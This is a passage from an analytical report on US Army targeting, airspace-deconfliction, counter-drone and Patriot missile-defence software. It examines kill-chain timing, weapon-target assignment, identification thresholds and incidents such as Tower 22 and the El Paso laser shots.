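Soldiers have since used the new software with rockets as well. Lockheed Martin says HIMARS launchers and M777 howitzers fired live in February 2026 with its prototype of the Army's new command network (Defence Industry Europe, *Lockheed Martin NGC2 prototype enables live-fire sensor-to-shooter operations*). Pugh (2026) reports in *Colorado National Guard integrates rocket launchers into active-duty targeting network* that in May a Colorado National Guard battalion connected its HIMARS launchers to the 4th Infantry Division's network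 and carried out an automated digital rocket mission. Arnold and colleagues write that by July the AXS team had supported live-fire experiments with "major artillery platforms".

AFATDS is still in use, though. In April 2024 the Army expected AXS to essentially replace it by 2030, according to DVIDS's *Artillery Execution Suite streamlines flow of data for the modern battlefield* (2024). In December 2025 the Army gave RTX $15.4 million for AFATDS upgrades, due to be finished by December 2029. The 25th Infantry Division, in Hawaii, has tested whether its new network can exchange data with AFATDS, because the other services it would fight beside use AFATDS.

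### How much of AXS is AI?

AXS is mostly ordinary automation, judging by its developers' descriptions. Arnold and colleagues call it safety-critical software and discuss ballistics, testing and delivery, but do not mention AI. The centre where they work is also building the United States Ballistics Library, a new set of trajectory calculations that other programs can use. Calculating firing data is a poor use for a model that learns from examples, because the physics is well known and engineers must be able to check that the same inputs always give the same answer.

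If fixed rules count as AI, AFATDS also qualifies. Military & Aerospace Electronics calls it one of the US military's first attempts to use AI on the battlefield, because its designers wrote expert knowledge into if-then rules. Programmers now treat such rules as conventional software, so the change from AFATDS to AXS is mainly in how the software is built, connected and updated.

Machine learning is used earlier in the chain. In February 2026, at the Lightning Surge 2 exercise, the 25th Infantry Division used an AI-aided data platform to process reports from different sensors and feed them to AXS. If a model in such a platform labels a lorry as a rocket launcher, AXS will still compute an accurate trajectory to the lorry, so testing AXS alone would not reveal the mistake.

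### One data layer for many applications

The platform at Lightning Surge 2 was part of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). Bailey describes NGC2 as a stack with four levels: applications such as AXS at the top, then data and AI, then computing infrastructure, and at the bottom "transport", the radios, satellite links and 5G networks that carry the data.

The Army used to give intelligence, logistics, fires and other functions their own systems, often on their own hardware. Connecting eight systems directly takes up to 28 links, each of which may need its own translation between data formats. With a shared data layer, each system needs only one connection. A drone operator's report enters the layer once, and every application that subscribes to that kind of data receives it. AXS can use the report's coordinates for a fire mission while an intelligence application adds the same report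 to its map.

Models can use the layer in the same way. A model could subscribe to drone images and publish its detections for other applications. NGC2 also gives the artillery data on enemy jamming, which used to be readily available only to electronic-warfare staff. A fires officer who can see that jamming covers the target area might choose a munition that doesn't depend on satellite navigation.

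The same design spreads mistakes quickly. With separate systems, two staffs sometimes held different coordinates for the same target, which could alert them to a problem. If both staffs read from one layer, they will agree even when the coordinate is wrong.

Two industry teams built the prototypes. Anduril leads the team for the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado under a contract worth nearly $100 million, and its partners include Palantir and Microsoft, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2*. For the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, Lockheed Martin works with the smaller companies Raft, Accelint and Rune (Lockheed Martin, 2026). The 4th has been testing all four levels of the stack, while the 25th has mainly been testing new data software and applications on its existing network.

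The lower levels limit what the applications can do near the front. A fire order may be only a few hundred bytes long. Over a poor radio link that carries 10 kilobits a second, a 500-byte order takes less than half a second to send, but a 5-megabyte photograph takes more than an hour. A 5G link at 10 megabits a second would carry the photograph in four seconds. Slow links are one reason to run recognition models on the drones themselves, despite their small computers. Applications also need local copies of important data to keep working if a link fails, but these copies go out of date.

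Lt. Col. Adam Brinkman of the 25th Infantry Division describes the links from sensor to network and from network to gun as the "first mile, last mile" problem. At Lightning Surge 2 the division used a private 5G network to send missions from the fire direction officer to the guns, with satellite radios as a backup. Bailey says it was the first time the Army had used private 5G as the main path for this. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, says in *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2* (Walker, 2026) that the choice between satellite and 5G should depend on the commander's view of the risk that day.

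On 29 July 2026, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to spread beyond the two prototype divisions. The headquarters of I Corps will receive it first, later in 2026, followed by some of the units under it. According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), the service has agreed a common baseline for the data layer with industry, so each formation can run its own applications and radios on a similar core. More than 60 companies now contribute.

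The announcement came at the end of Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, where the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 against an opposing force in desert heat. Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized" and said his division would spend another year refining how it fights with NGC2. The Army has decided to give the system to more units while it is still changing rather than wait, and Driscoll said the bigger risk was "not moving fast enough".

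### Clearing the sky

AXS and the data layer can deliver firing data quickly, but the rocket still has to cross airspace that helicopters, drones and jets are using. Fires staff cannot clear that airspace alone, because they have to check measures set by other units, such as a corridor reserved for helicopters. According to the Lieber Institute article, this process greatly slows counterfire when the airspace is crowded or the data are scattered across several systems.

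DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution (ASTARTE) programme with the Army and Air Force to address this problem. DARPA's *Real-time Airspace Awareness and De-confliction for Future Battles* (2020) attributes the need for the programme to the growing number of drones, aircraft and munitions over future battlefields. Raytheon, a part of RTX, developed the software, which combines data from existing command systems, predicts who will use which airspace, and offers the staff ways to resolve conflicts.

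The prediction matters because a shell passes through any one piece of sky only briefly. Suppose a drone has a corridor between 2,000 and 3,000 metres up, and a shell climbs through it at 250 metres a second. The shell crosses the corridor in four seconds, during which a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 200 metres. Staff working by hand might close the whole corridor for ten minutes to be safe. Software that has the drone's route and the shell's path can check whether the two will be in the same place at the same time, with a margin for error. If so, it can suggest delaying the shot by a few seconds, moving the drone or using another gun.

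The margin has to grow when the data are poor. If the drone's last reported position is 30 seconds old, the drone may now be 1.5 kilometres from that point. A friendly aircraft that has never reported its position will not appear in the calculation, so a faster check is safer only if the data are complete.

In late 2022 the agency connected ASTARTE to the Army's airspace planning tools in a simulated battle at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. According to DARPA (2023), the Army's software sent requests specifying start and end points, timing and a range of altitudes, and ASTARTE returned complete flight paths that avoided the reserved airspace. The programme's manager said ASTARTE could create complex alternative routes in seconds.

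Army and Air Force personnel later tried ASTARTE in a mock JAGIC at Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada, using simulated data and live data from an air exercise. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force, Army Battle Labs work with DARPA on ASTARTE* reports that participants relied less on older systems than in previous tests and said they better understood how the software carried out its tasks. The developers had worked on showing users how it arrives at its options. That is useful to someone who must approve a route through airspace with a crewed helicopter in it, but the account gives no error rate. After another demonstration at Project Convergence Capstone 5 in 2025, RTX (2025) said ASTARTE had saved time and improved decisions compared with manual methods, but it also gave no figures.

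The 4th Infantry Division used the Realtime Airspace Management Suite (RAMS), software to which several companies contributed, at Fort Irwin in July 2026. Ballew (2026) reports in *When Seconds Count*, an Army article, that JAGIC operators using RAMS cut the time needed to resolve airspace conflicts from more than 45 minutes to under 5. Ballew does not say how many cases the comparison covers or how complicated they were. A cut of that size would be important for planned attacks, but five minutes may still be too long for a target about to drive away.

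### FIRESTORM and the 20-second claim

The Army made its best-known claim about speed in September 2020, at the first Project Convergence exercise in Yuma, Arizona. There it used FIRESTORM, a weapon-pairing program that was a forerunner of the tools in today's networks. FIRESTORM recommended a shooter based on the terrain, the available weapons, their distance from the target and the number of other threats. It also prevented several units from firing at the same target, a problem operators otherwise had to resolve by telephone.

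C4ISRNet's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes the first engagement. Satellites photographed the battlefield and sent the images to a ground station in Washington State, where a program called Prometheus combined the data and identified a target. The target appeared on the Tactical Assault Kit in Arizona, and FIRESTORM recommended a long-range cannon. Operators approved, and the cannon fired at the target 40 kilometres away. Identifying the target and sending the orders took less time than the shell's flight.

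Army officials claimed that such software had cut sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, but added that the result depended on network quality and the number of relays. Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill* (2020), where he spoke of going from "tens of minutes to seconds" and said the Army was still collecting data for an exact number.

Roque, who watched the demonstration for the defence publisher Janes, reports in *Lessons learned* that the Army seemed to have achieved the 20-second goal, but that there were also multiple misfires and people there began asking whether the network was to blame. The claim is therefore credible as the time the chain could achieve when everything worked, but not as the typical time, which would have to include missions that failed or stalled.

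The accuracy of the first step was also uncertain. An Army official said Prometheus was still improving at identifying targets, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to confirm what it had found. Coffman said a person had to confirm a target was an enemy or a threat before artillery fired. That check can be quick in an exercise on a known range, but in a populated area it could easily take longer than the other steps combined.

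### Racing a launcher that can drive away

Whether 20 seconds or 5 minutes is fast enough depends on the enemy. A strike on a mobile launcher at a fixed coordinate can succeed only if

processing time + flight time < time until the launcher leaves.

Processing time and the launcher's time to leave both start when the sensor detects the launcher. In the Lieber Institute article's 50-kilometre example, processing and flight together take two to three minutes at best. The table shows what happens with other processing times if the rocket's flight always takes one minute.

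| Processing time | Total | Launcher leaves after 2 min | Launcher leaves after 4 min | Launcher leaves after 8 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 min 20 s | In time | In time | In time |
| 2 minutes | 3 min | Too late | In time | In time |
| 5 minutes | 6 min | Too late | Too late | In time |
| 20 minutes | 21 min | Too late | Too late | Too late |

Cutting processing time from five minutes to two would help only against some launchers. It would catch one that leaves after four minutes, but one that leaves after two would still escape, and five minutes was already fast enough for one that stays for eight. Breaking Defense reports that, judging by the war in Ukraine, artillery has to move within seven to eight minutes or come under fire. An enemy crew that left after seven minutes would leave six for processing. If clearing the airspace took five of those, one minute would remain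 for everything else.

Averages can mislead for the same reason. Suppose a unit usually needs two minutes, but needs six in one mission out of five because it has to wait for clearance. Its average of 2.8 minutes looks good enough against a launcher that leaves after four, but the unit would be late in one-fifth of its missions. Shortening the rare long delays would then help more than taking seconds off the usual time.

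Software can do little about when the enemy leaves, and it can reduce flight time only by recommending a closer launcher or a faster weapon. Most of the time saved has to come from processing, only part of which is calculation. Suppose a two-minute process consists of 30 seconds to check the target, 50 for airspace, 10 to compute and send the order, and 30 for approval. If better software cuts the airspace step to 10 seconds and the order to 5, the total falls to 75 seconds. Human checking and approval then take 60 seconds, or 80% of the total, up from half. Cutting the total much further would mean shortening those two steps.

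Commanders can also save time by reserving airspace over a battery and along its likely lines of fire before the battle, or by letting a lower headquarters approve certain missions. According to the Lieber Institute article, approval at several levels can quickly extend the timeline. Commanders can also try to find enemy launchers before they fire, which gives the staff more time to examine each target, but launchers are harder to find then.

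### What the missile decides after launch

An ordinary shell cannot steer after it is fired, and a satellite-guided rocket steers to the coordinate in its order. If the enemy launcher has left, either will hit the empty spot or whatever has moved into it. The same applies to the first version of the Precision Strike Missile when the Army fires it at a fixed coordinate. Calibre Defence's *US soldiers fire PrSM from all platforms in milestone test* reports that soldiers fired the missile from both the HIMARS and the tracked M270A2 launcher in September 2025, but those tests checked the missile's compatibility with its launchers.

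A seeker, a sensor in the missile's nose, would change how much time is available, because the missile could still hit a target that moved during the flight, as long as it stayed within the area the seeker can search. The Army has long planned to add one to a later version, chiefly for use against ships. A ship sailing at 55 kilometres an hour for six minutes could be anywhere within 5.5 kilometres of its last known position, a circle of about 95 square kilometres. If a warship and a ferry are both inside that circle, the missile has to tell them apart.

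It is not publicly known how much of the target selection the missile will be allowed to do. The crew could load a description of one object before launch, in which case a person has selected the target and the seeker has to find it again and follow it. Alternatively, the seeker could search an area for any object of a certain type and pick the best match. A person would then have approved the area and the type of target, but the missile would select the individual ship. Unless the missile has a data link through which someone can check or cancel that selection, the last chance to correct a mistake is before launch.

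## How counter-drone software identifies threats and assigns weapons

A counter-drone crew has to identify a drone and choose a weapon while the drone is flying towards them. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* summarises a handbook that Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401), the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation, released in July 2026. It gives speeds of 20 to 45 miles an hour (9 to 20 metres a second) for small commercial drones and 70 to 140 miles an hour (31 to 63 metres a second) for medium ones, such as Iran's Shahed-136. If a sensor detects a drone 5 kilometres away, the crew has at least four minutes before a small drone reaches them, but only 100 seconds if the drone is flying at 50 metres a second.

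In that time the crew and its software have to complete every step of the kill chain up to firing.

### One drone, four kinds of sensor

JIATF-401 advises units to combine several kinds of sensor because none is sufficient alone. Radar measures a drone's range, direction and speed. Radio-frequency receivers pick up the signals between the drone and its pilot, cameras record the drone's shape or heat, and microphones detect the sound of its motor and propellers.

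These reports are hard to match because they contain different information. A simple radio receiver gives a direction but no distance. If the direction may be off by two degrees, a drone 3 kilometres away could be about 105 metres to either side of the indicated line, so the receiver cannot show which of two drones 50 metres apart sent a signal. Acoustic reports lag because sound takes about three seconds to travel a kilometre, and in that time a drone flying at 50 metres a second moves about 150 metres. Unless the software corrects for the delay, it may create two tracks for one drone.

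To keep a track going, the software predicts where the drone will be at the next measurement. Suppose a radar detects a drone 3,000 metres away, approaching at 50 metres a second, and measures again two seconds later. The software predicts a distance of 2,900 metres. A detection at 2,920 metres is close enough to belong to the same track, while one at 3,200 metres probably comes from another object. If the drone turns sharply or passes behind a building, the software may lose the track and start a new one, which may lack the label an operator gave the old one.

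Hills, buildings, trees and weather distort what sensors measure. According to JIATF-401, detection usually fails because planners did not model these effects together with radio interference and network coverage, not because the equipment is defective.

### Bird, friendly, civilian or hostile

Identification is the hardest step because the crew needs to know both what an object is and who is flying it. Sensors are much better at determining what it is. A camera can distinguish a quadcopter from a gull, but a quadcopter looks the same whether a hobbyist or a smuggler is flying it. To recognise a friendly drone, the crew needs an identification signal, a flight plan or a message from its operators.

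Having more time does not always allow officials to identify a drone. In December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on and off for 17 days. The base moved its F-22 fighters before officials could establish what the drones were, who was flying them and why.

Software can use a radio signal as evidence that a track is a drone, but the absence of a signal does not rule one out. Suppose that 90 of every 100 small, slow tracks near a base are birds and 10 are drones. A receiver picks up a control signal from 80% of the drones and wrongly matches a stray signal to 2% of the birds. A track with a signal then has an 82% chance of being a drone, while a track without one has a 2% chance. A crew that ignored tracks without a signal would usually be right, but it would miss drones that fly a preset route or receive commands through a fibre-optic cable. The US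 military used both types in a counter-drone exercise at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in October 2025.

How certain a crew should be before firing depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a hostile drone would do damage worth 10, and shooting down a friendly one would cost 50. If p is the probability that the drone is hostile, firing makes sense only when

p × 10 > (1 − p) × 50,

which means that p has to exceed 83%. If the object could be an aircraft with people aboard, and the cost of that mistake is 10,000, the threshold rises to 99.9%. A rule that suits a desert outpost could therefore be reckless beside an airport.

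### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 70 other people at Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan. Officials told the Associated Press the next day that US forces may have mistaken it for an American drone returning to the base (The Columbian).

The Army's investigation instead blamed the crew in the base's operations centre for failing to assess an unknown object on radar, according to a Washington Post account in Stars and Stripes (2025). At 5:30 a.m. the crew was watching an American drone at the end of its flight. A minute later the radar showed the unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew and a powerful camera were still following the American drone. The attacking drone exploded in the living quarters about four minutes after the radar had detected it. Crew members said they had not seen the drone on their screens, and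 described two objects that they took for birds or considered too far away to matter.

If the crew confused two drones, a more reliable identification signal might have helped. If nobody assessed the unknown track, an alarm for any unidentified object heading towards the base would have been more useful. But the radars at Tower 22 did not classify objects as drones, so this alarm would also have sounded for birds, and a tired crew might have learned to ignore it.

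An alarm could have given the soldiers up to four minutes to take cover, but the base might still not have been able to stop the drone. It had only electronic counter-drone defences, and the Army's regional headquarters had denied its requests for a better radar and for a system that could shoot drones down. Investigators also found that the night crew was exhausted and, with no officer in charge, "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions", a problem that better classification would not have solved.

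### Two laser shots near El Paso

In February 2026, operators near El Paso, Texas, made the opposite mistake and fired at objects that were not threats. Early that month, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) aimed a laser at a suspected drug-cartel drone. The laser was an Army-owned LOCUST, according to Bloomberg Government's *El Paso Shutdown Puts Focus on Army’s Struggle to Counter Drones* (2026). A US official told NPR that CBP had shot the object down and that it now appeared to have been a party balloon (Michigan Public, 2026). But *‘Our heads are exploding’* (Funk and Toropin, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the laser hit nothing. CBP had not coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which closed the airspace over the city for several hours.

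On 26 February the military used a laser to destroy a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, about 80 kilometres southeast of El Paso. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which had not told the military it was flying one, according to DroneXL (2026).

Better image recognition might have prevented the shot at the balloon, if there was one, but it would not have saved the CBP drone, because correctly identifying it as a drone would not have shown who was flying it. The military crew needed to know about CBP's flight, which a shared display could have shown only if CBP had entered it or the drone had broadcast its identity.

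Funk and Toropin cite an official count of more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the border in the last six months of 2024, or almost 150 a day. If crews misidentified 1% of them, they would make about ten mistakes a week.

The Pentagon and the FAA agreed to test the anti-drone laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in March (Los Angeles Times, *After airspace snafus, Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests*, 2026). In April the FAA approved its use along the border and said it posed no increased risk to the flying public (The Straits Times, *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico*). That finding concerns passenger aircraft and doesn't show that crews can tell a CBP drone from a cartel's. In November five federal departments agreed on a process for evaluating counter-drone technology before they deploy it (Singsit, *US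 agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats*, 2026).

### Which drone comes first

Once the crew has identified the hostile tracks, the software ranks them, mainly by time to impact and by the value of what they are approaching. The nearest drone is not always the most urgent. Suppose one drone is 3 kilometres from a fuel depot and flying at 50 metres a second, and a second is 1 kilometre from a truck park and flying at 15 metres a second. The first will reach the depot in 60 seconds, and the second will reach the trucks in 67. If the second drone sped up to 20 metres a second, it would arrive in 50 seconds. The software would then need a rule for weighing its ten-second lead against the higher value of the depot.

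Time to impact is a poor measure of the threat from a reconnaissance drone, which isn't meant to hit anything. JIATF-401 points out that such a drone may achieve its purpose by recording a few minutes of video, even if the defenders later destroy it. A ranking that ignores likely purpose would put the drone near the bottom while it finds targets for the next attack.

### Sending the best weapon to the second-best target

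The software next has to divide a limited number of effectors among the drones. Mathematicians call this the weapon-target assignment problem. In words, the aim is to minimise the damage that the defenders should expect from the drones that get through. In symbols, the software looks for the assignment with the lowest value of

Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ).

Here Vᵢ is the damage that drone i would do, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that effector j stops it. The term in brackets is the chance that the effector misses. Π multiplies the miss probabilities of all the effectors sent against one drone, and Σ adds the results for all the drones. If the crew sends nothing against a drone, its full Vᵢ counts as a loss.

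In an invented example, a large drone worth 10 and a small one worth 6 attack defenders who have one shot with each of two effectors. Effector A, an interceptor, has a 0.9 probability of stopping the large drone and a 0.8 probability of stopping the small one. Effector B, a jammer, has a 0.7 probability of stopping the large drone, which depends on a radio link, but only a 0.2 probability of stopping the small one.

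| Assignment | Expected loss, large drone | Expected loss, small drone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against large, B against small | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 | 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 5.8 |
| B against large, A against small | 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Both against large | 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Both against small | 10.0 | 6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 10.96 |

A crew in a hurry might send its best weapon against the most dangerous drone, which gives an expected loss of 5.8. Swapping the two weapons' targets cuts the loss to 4.2, because the jammer is reasonably good against the large drone and nearly useless against the small one. The swap remains the best plan until the large drone's value reaches almost 18, above which the best plan is to use both weapons against it.

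People can solve this example on paper, but the number of possible assignments grows quickly as drones and effectors are added. With 20 drones and 6 effectors, each able to engage one drone or hold fire, there are 21⁶, or about 86 million. No known method is guaranteed to find the best assignment quickly in every large case, so software may instead look for a good one that it can compute in time.

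The best assignment also depends on the probabilities. If the jammer's real chance of stopping the large drone were 0.4 instead of 0.7, the recommended swap would produce an expected loss of 7.2, and the crew's first instinct would have been better. Developers can estimate these probabilities from past engagements, but the estimates can become wrong if the enemy changes its drones.

Multiplying the miss probabilities assumes that the effectors fail independently. Two jammers that each have a 70% chance of stopping a drone would then let 9% of drones through. But suppose one drone in five doesn't depend on any signal the jammers can jam, and each jammer stops 87.5% of the others. Each jammer still stops 70% of all drones, but together they now let 21% through. Adding a gun or an interceptor would help more than adding another jammer.

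The basic formula also leaves out the price of each shot, the danger from falling debris and the need to save ammunition for a second wave. JIATF-401 wants units to treat physical destruction as a last resort, partly because it carries the greatest risk of harm to nearby people and property. At Eglin, jammers sometimes had too little range, nets did not catch drones reliably, and soldiers with rifles struggled to hit them at night.

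### Twenty approvals in 100 seconds

Suppose 20 drones appear together 5 kilometres from a base, all flying towards it at 50 metres a second. They will arrive in 100 seconds. If one operator needs five seconds to check and approve each engagement, approving all 20 also takes 100 seconds, so the operator finishes as the drones reach the base.

The usable time is shorter because the weapons need time to work. If an interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach a drone and has to hit it at least a kilometre from the base, the last useful launch comes 60 seconds after detection. The operator can approve only 12 engagements by then. Detecting the drones at 8 kilometres would add a minute, enough for 12 more approvals, without shortening the checks. A second operator would also help, but the Army wants smaller crews.

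Having more time also saves ammunition. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping a drone. If the crew fires two at once, the chance is 96%. If the crew has time to fire one and launch the second only if the first fails, the chance is still 96%, but the crew uses only 1.2 interceptors on average.

The operator can also save time by approving several tracks at once. If the operator sorts the 20 drones into four groups of five and spends ten seconds on each group, approval takes 40 seconds, or only two seconds per track. Suppose that each track independently has a 2% chance of not being a hostile drone. There is then a 33% chance that the 20 include at least one such track, and an operator who looks only at the group is less likely to notice it. Software could lower the risk by keeping any track that has conflicting sensor reports or is close to a known friendly flight out of the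 groups, so that the operator checks those tracks one by one.

Northrop Grumman (2024) advertises an AI feature that lets soldiers defeat drone swarms with "a single button click on a mobile tablet". This wording suggests one click can approve a plan to engage many drones. If so, how much the operator decides depends on what the tablet shows about each track.

With a human on the loop, the operator would no longer have to press a button for each of 20 drones, but would still have to find any friendly one among them before an effector reached it. Pentagon policy makes an exception for some such defences against saturation attacks, in which many weapons arrive together.

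Government organisations describe this division of work differently. JIATF-401 presents AI as a tool for sorting and flagging sensor data, and says it "does not counter drones. People do." But in the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center supports border operations with C-UAS technology*, an official at the center, an Army laboratory, says a main objective is "to make decisions at machine speed" with AI. Both descriptions could fit a system in which an operator acts on a group of tracks with a single click.

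### From FAAD C2 to Lattice

The Army's established software for identifying drone threats and assigning weapons to them is Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control (FAAD C2), made by Northrop Grumman. It connects fire-control radars to weapons such as lasers and the Coyote, a small interceptor, according to Defense Daily's *FAAD C2 Proving Success In Counter-Drone Operations; Upgrades Planned, Gainey Says*. Breaking Defense's *Northrop Grumman adds AI to Army’s command system for counter-drone defense* (2024) reports that FAAD C2 has been the core software of the Pentagon's counter-drone systems since 2020.

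Northrop announced the single-click AI add-on, the Advanced Battle Manager, in October 2024. It recommends an effector for each target and is meant to avoid hitting friendly aircraft. Northrop says that it trained the algorithms on years of live-fire data and that the software can produce an engagement plan in less than a quarter of a second. Even if that is right, faster calculation would save little of the 100 seconds in the example above, where approving one drone takes 20 times as long as producing the plan.

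A year later, the Army chose Anduril's Lattice to replace FAAD C2, after a competition run by the Army's missile office and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon. *Army picks Anduril for counter-drone fire control system* (Breaking Defense, 2025) names one rival product, Northrop's AiON. The Army's product manager says in *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025) that the competition allowed a rigorous evaluation in realistic conditions, but the announcement contains no scores for either product.

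The radars, cameras and effectors stay in service, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Anduril Wins Army Counter-UAS Fire-Control Competition*. Crews get a new screen, and Lattice takes over ranking tracks and assigning shots. Units therefore have to retrain and check the new software's timing and stability. They may have to do this again, because Col. Guy Yelverton, who leads the Army's counter-drone product office, plans competitions at least every two years. Frequent competitions help the Army keep up with new drones, but each change of supplier would make some of the crews' experience with the old software obsolete.

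In November 2025 Anduril announced that Lattice would also serve IBCS Maneuver, the mobile counter-drone part of the Army's wider air-defence network. The Army wants a smaller system because the existing IBCS hardware is hard to move and set up, according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program*. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, says the software has to support both a platoon leader with small sensors spread across several vehicles and the commander of a fixed base. Anduril says one operator will be able to manage several threats at once. Munoz's *US Army, Anduril reach deal on IBCS Maneuver programme* notes that the company did not disclose the contract's cost or duration.

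The Army gave Anduril a much larger contract in March 2026, worth up to $20 billion. Defense Daily's *Anduril Nabs $20 Billion Army Award For Enterprise-Wide Counter-Drone Solutions* describes it as combining the company's software, hardware and services. The first order was for $87 million, less than 0.5% of the maximum. JIATF-401 placed that order to make Lattice its common command software for counter-drone work, according to Unmanned Airspace's *JIATF-401 USD87M contract is Anduril’s first task order under new enterprise agreement*.

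JIATF-401 has broad authority over what others buy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the Army set it up in August 2025, and it reports to the deputy defence secretary. Its director, Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, can approve up to $50 million for each counter-drone effort and decides whether to adopt equipment that a single service has developed, according to ExecutiveGov's *BG Matt Ross*. In a statement quoted by PJ Media's *America Steps Up Drone Defense With New Tracking System* (2026), Ross said testing and a visit to Ukraine had convinced him that "a common command and control system is needed".

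A common system could have helped at Fort Hancock if both the military and CBP had used it to share information about their flights. But if a software update made Lattice worse at recognising one kind of drone, every organisation that installed the update would have the same weakness.

### What the companies showed at Yuma

Northrop and Anduril have tested their software at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Shephard Media's *Northrop Grumman counter-UAS architecture impresses in live-fire trials* reports that in one Northrop trial, FAAD C2 linked eight sensors and six effectors against a simultaneous attack by drones, rockets, artillery and mortars. The trial showed that it could combine many devices on one display. Northrop says it successfully tested the Advanced Battle Manager at Yuma in the spring and late summer of 2024.

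Anduril reports that during a seven-day trial, Lattice connected within hours to a sensor and an effector the company had not known about in advance. The company also claims four kills in four live-fire intercepts. Four intercepts are too few to establish a success rate, because a system that stops 70% of drones would have a 24% chance of stopping all four. The speed of the connection is more informative, because the Army keeps adding new sensors and effectors.

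In September 2026, US Northern Command used Lattice as the standard for other companies' products in Falcon Peak 26.2, an exercise at Yuma Proving Ground. *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) reports that at least 20 vendors took part and had to feed their radar tracks and targeting data into Lattice. Robert Fletcher, who leads the proving ground's sensor team, said there were 15 to 30 opportunities to intercept drones, but Vincent does not give the results.

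The exercise could show which products work with Lattice, but it was less suited to testing Lattice itself because every vendor used it. If an interceptor missed, the cause could have been the interceptor, the radar, or a delay in passing the track through Lattice. To measure Lattice's contribution, the testers would have to run the same sensors and effectors with different command software.

### Aiming a gun from a moving vehicle

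The Army is also writing its own fire-control software for remote gun stations, which soldiers operate from inside a vehicle. The software is used after someone has chosen the target drone, mainly to work out where to point the gun.

The gun has to aim ahead of the drone. A bullet averaging 700 metres a second needs about 0.7 seconds to cover 500 metres, and a drone crossing at 20 metres a second moves 14 metres in that time. If the vehicle carrying the gun is driving sideways at 10 metres a second, its motion also carries the bullet about 7 metres sideways, so the software has to correct for that too. A small error in the drone's estimated speed can cause a miss.

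The Army's Armaments Center adapted the software from Gunslinger, a fire-control system originally meant for a reconnaissance helicopter. *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability* (Barth, 2026) reports that a moving vehicle using the software destroyed drones at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, in April 2026. The centre expects the mature software to reduce the rounds needed per drone, but Barth gives no hit rate or round count. The developers plan later tests with a faster vehicle and faster drones.

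## Automation in Army missile defence, from Patriot to IBCS

The Army's Patriot air and missile defence system has been able to fire without an operator's approval since it entered service in January 1984. A Patriot battery consists mainly of a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. It defends against aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. The crew needs automation most against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to do every step themselves.

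During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The causes matter again because the Army is connecting Patriot to other sensors and weapons through its IBCS network and wants smaller crews to operate the combined system.

### How Patriot classifies a track

Patriot's computer calculates an object's speed, altitude and direction from successive radar measurements and compares them with stored descriptions of threats. Once its motor has burned out, a ballistic missile follows a curve that depends on gravity and air resistance, so the computer can predict where it will land. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, flies towards the battery. An aircraft is usually slower than a ballistic missile and may turn.

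The battery also sends the object a coded radio signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. This exchange is called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). A correct answer is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken.

The screen in the control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. An icon is quick to read, but it doesn't show how well the track fits the criteria for that label. Suppose a rule labels a track an anti-radiation missile if it descends towards the battery at more than 200 metres a second and doesn't answer the IFF signal. A fast jet with a broken transponder would get the same label as it came in to land. Raising the minimum speed to 500 metres a second would exclude the jet, but also any slower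 missile, so the right minimum depends on which missiles the enemy has.

### Semi-automatic and automatic

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop).

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system from the early 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentification is much more likely. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle", meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous cases unreliably. The Army initially instructed Patriot crews not to use automatic mode.

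That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were lost, and Hawley says the Army came home with too much trust in the automatic mode. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the dangers. Over the following years the Army shortened operators' training and staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers.

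### The Tornado

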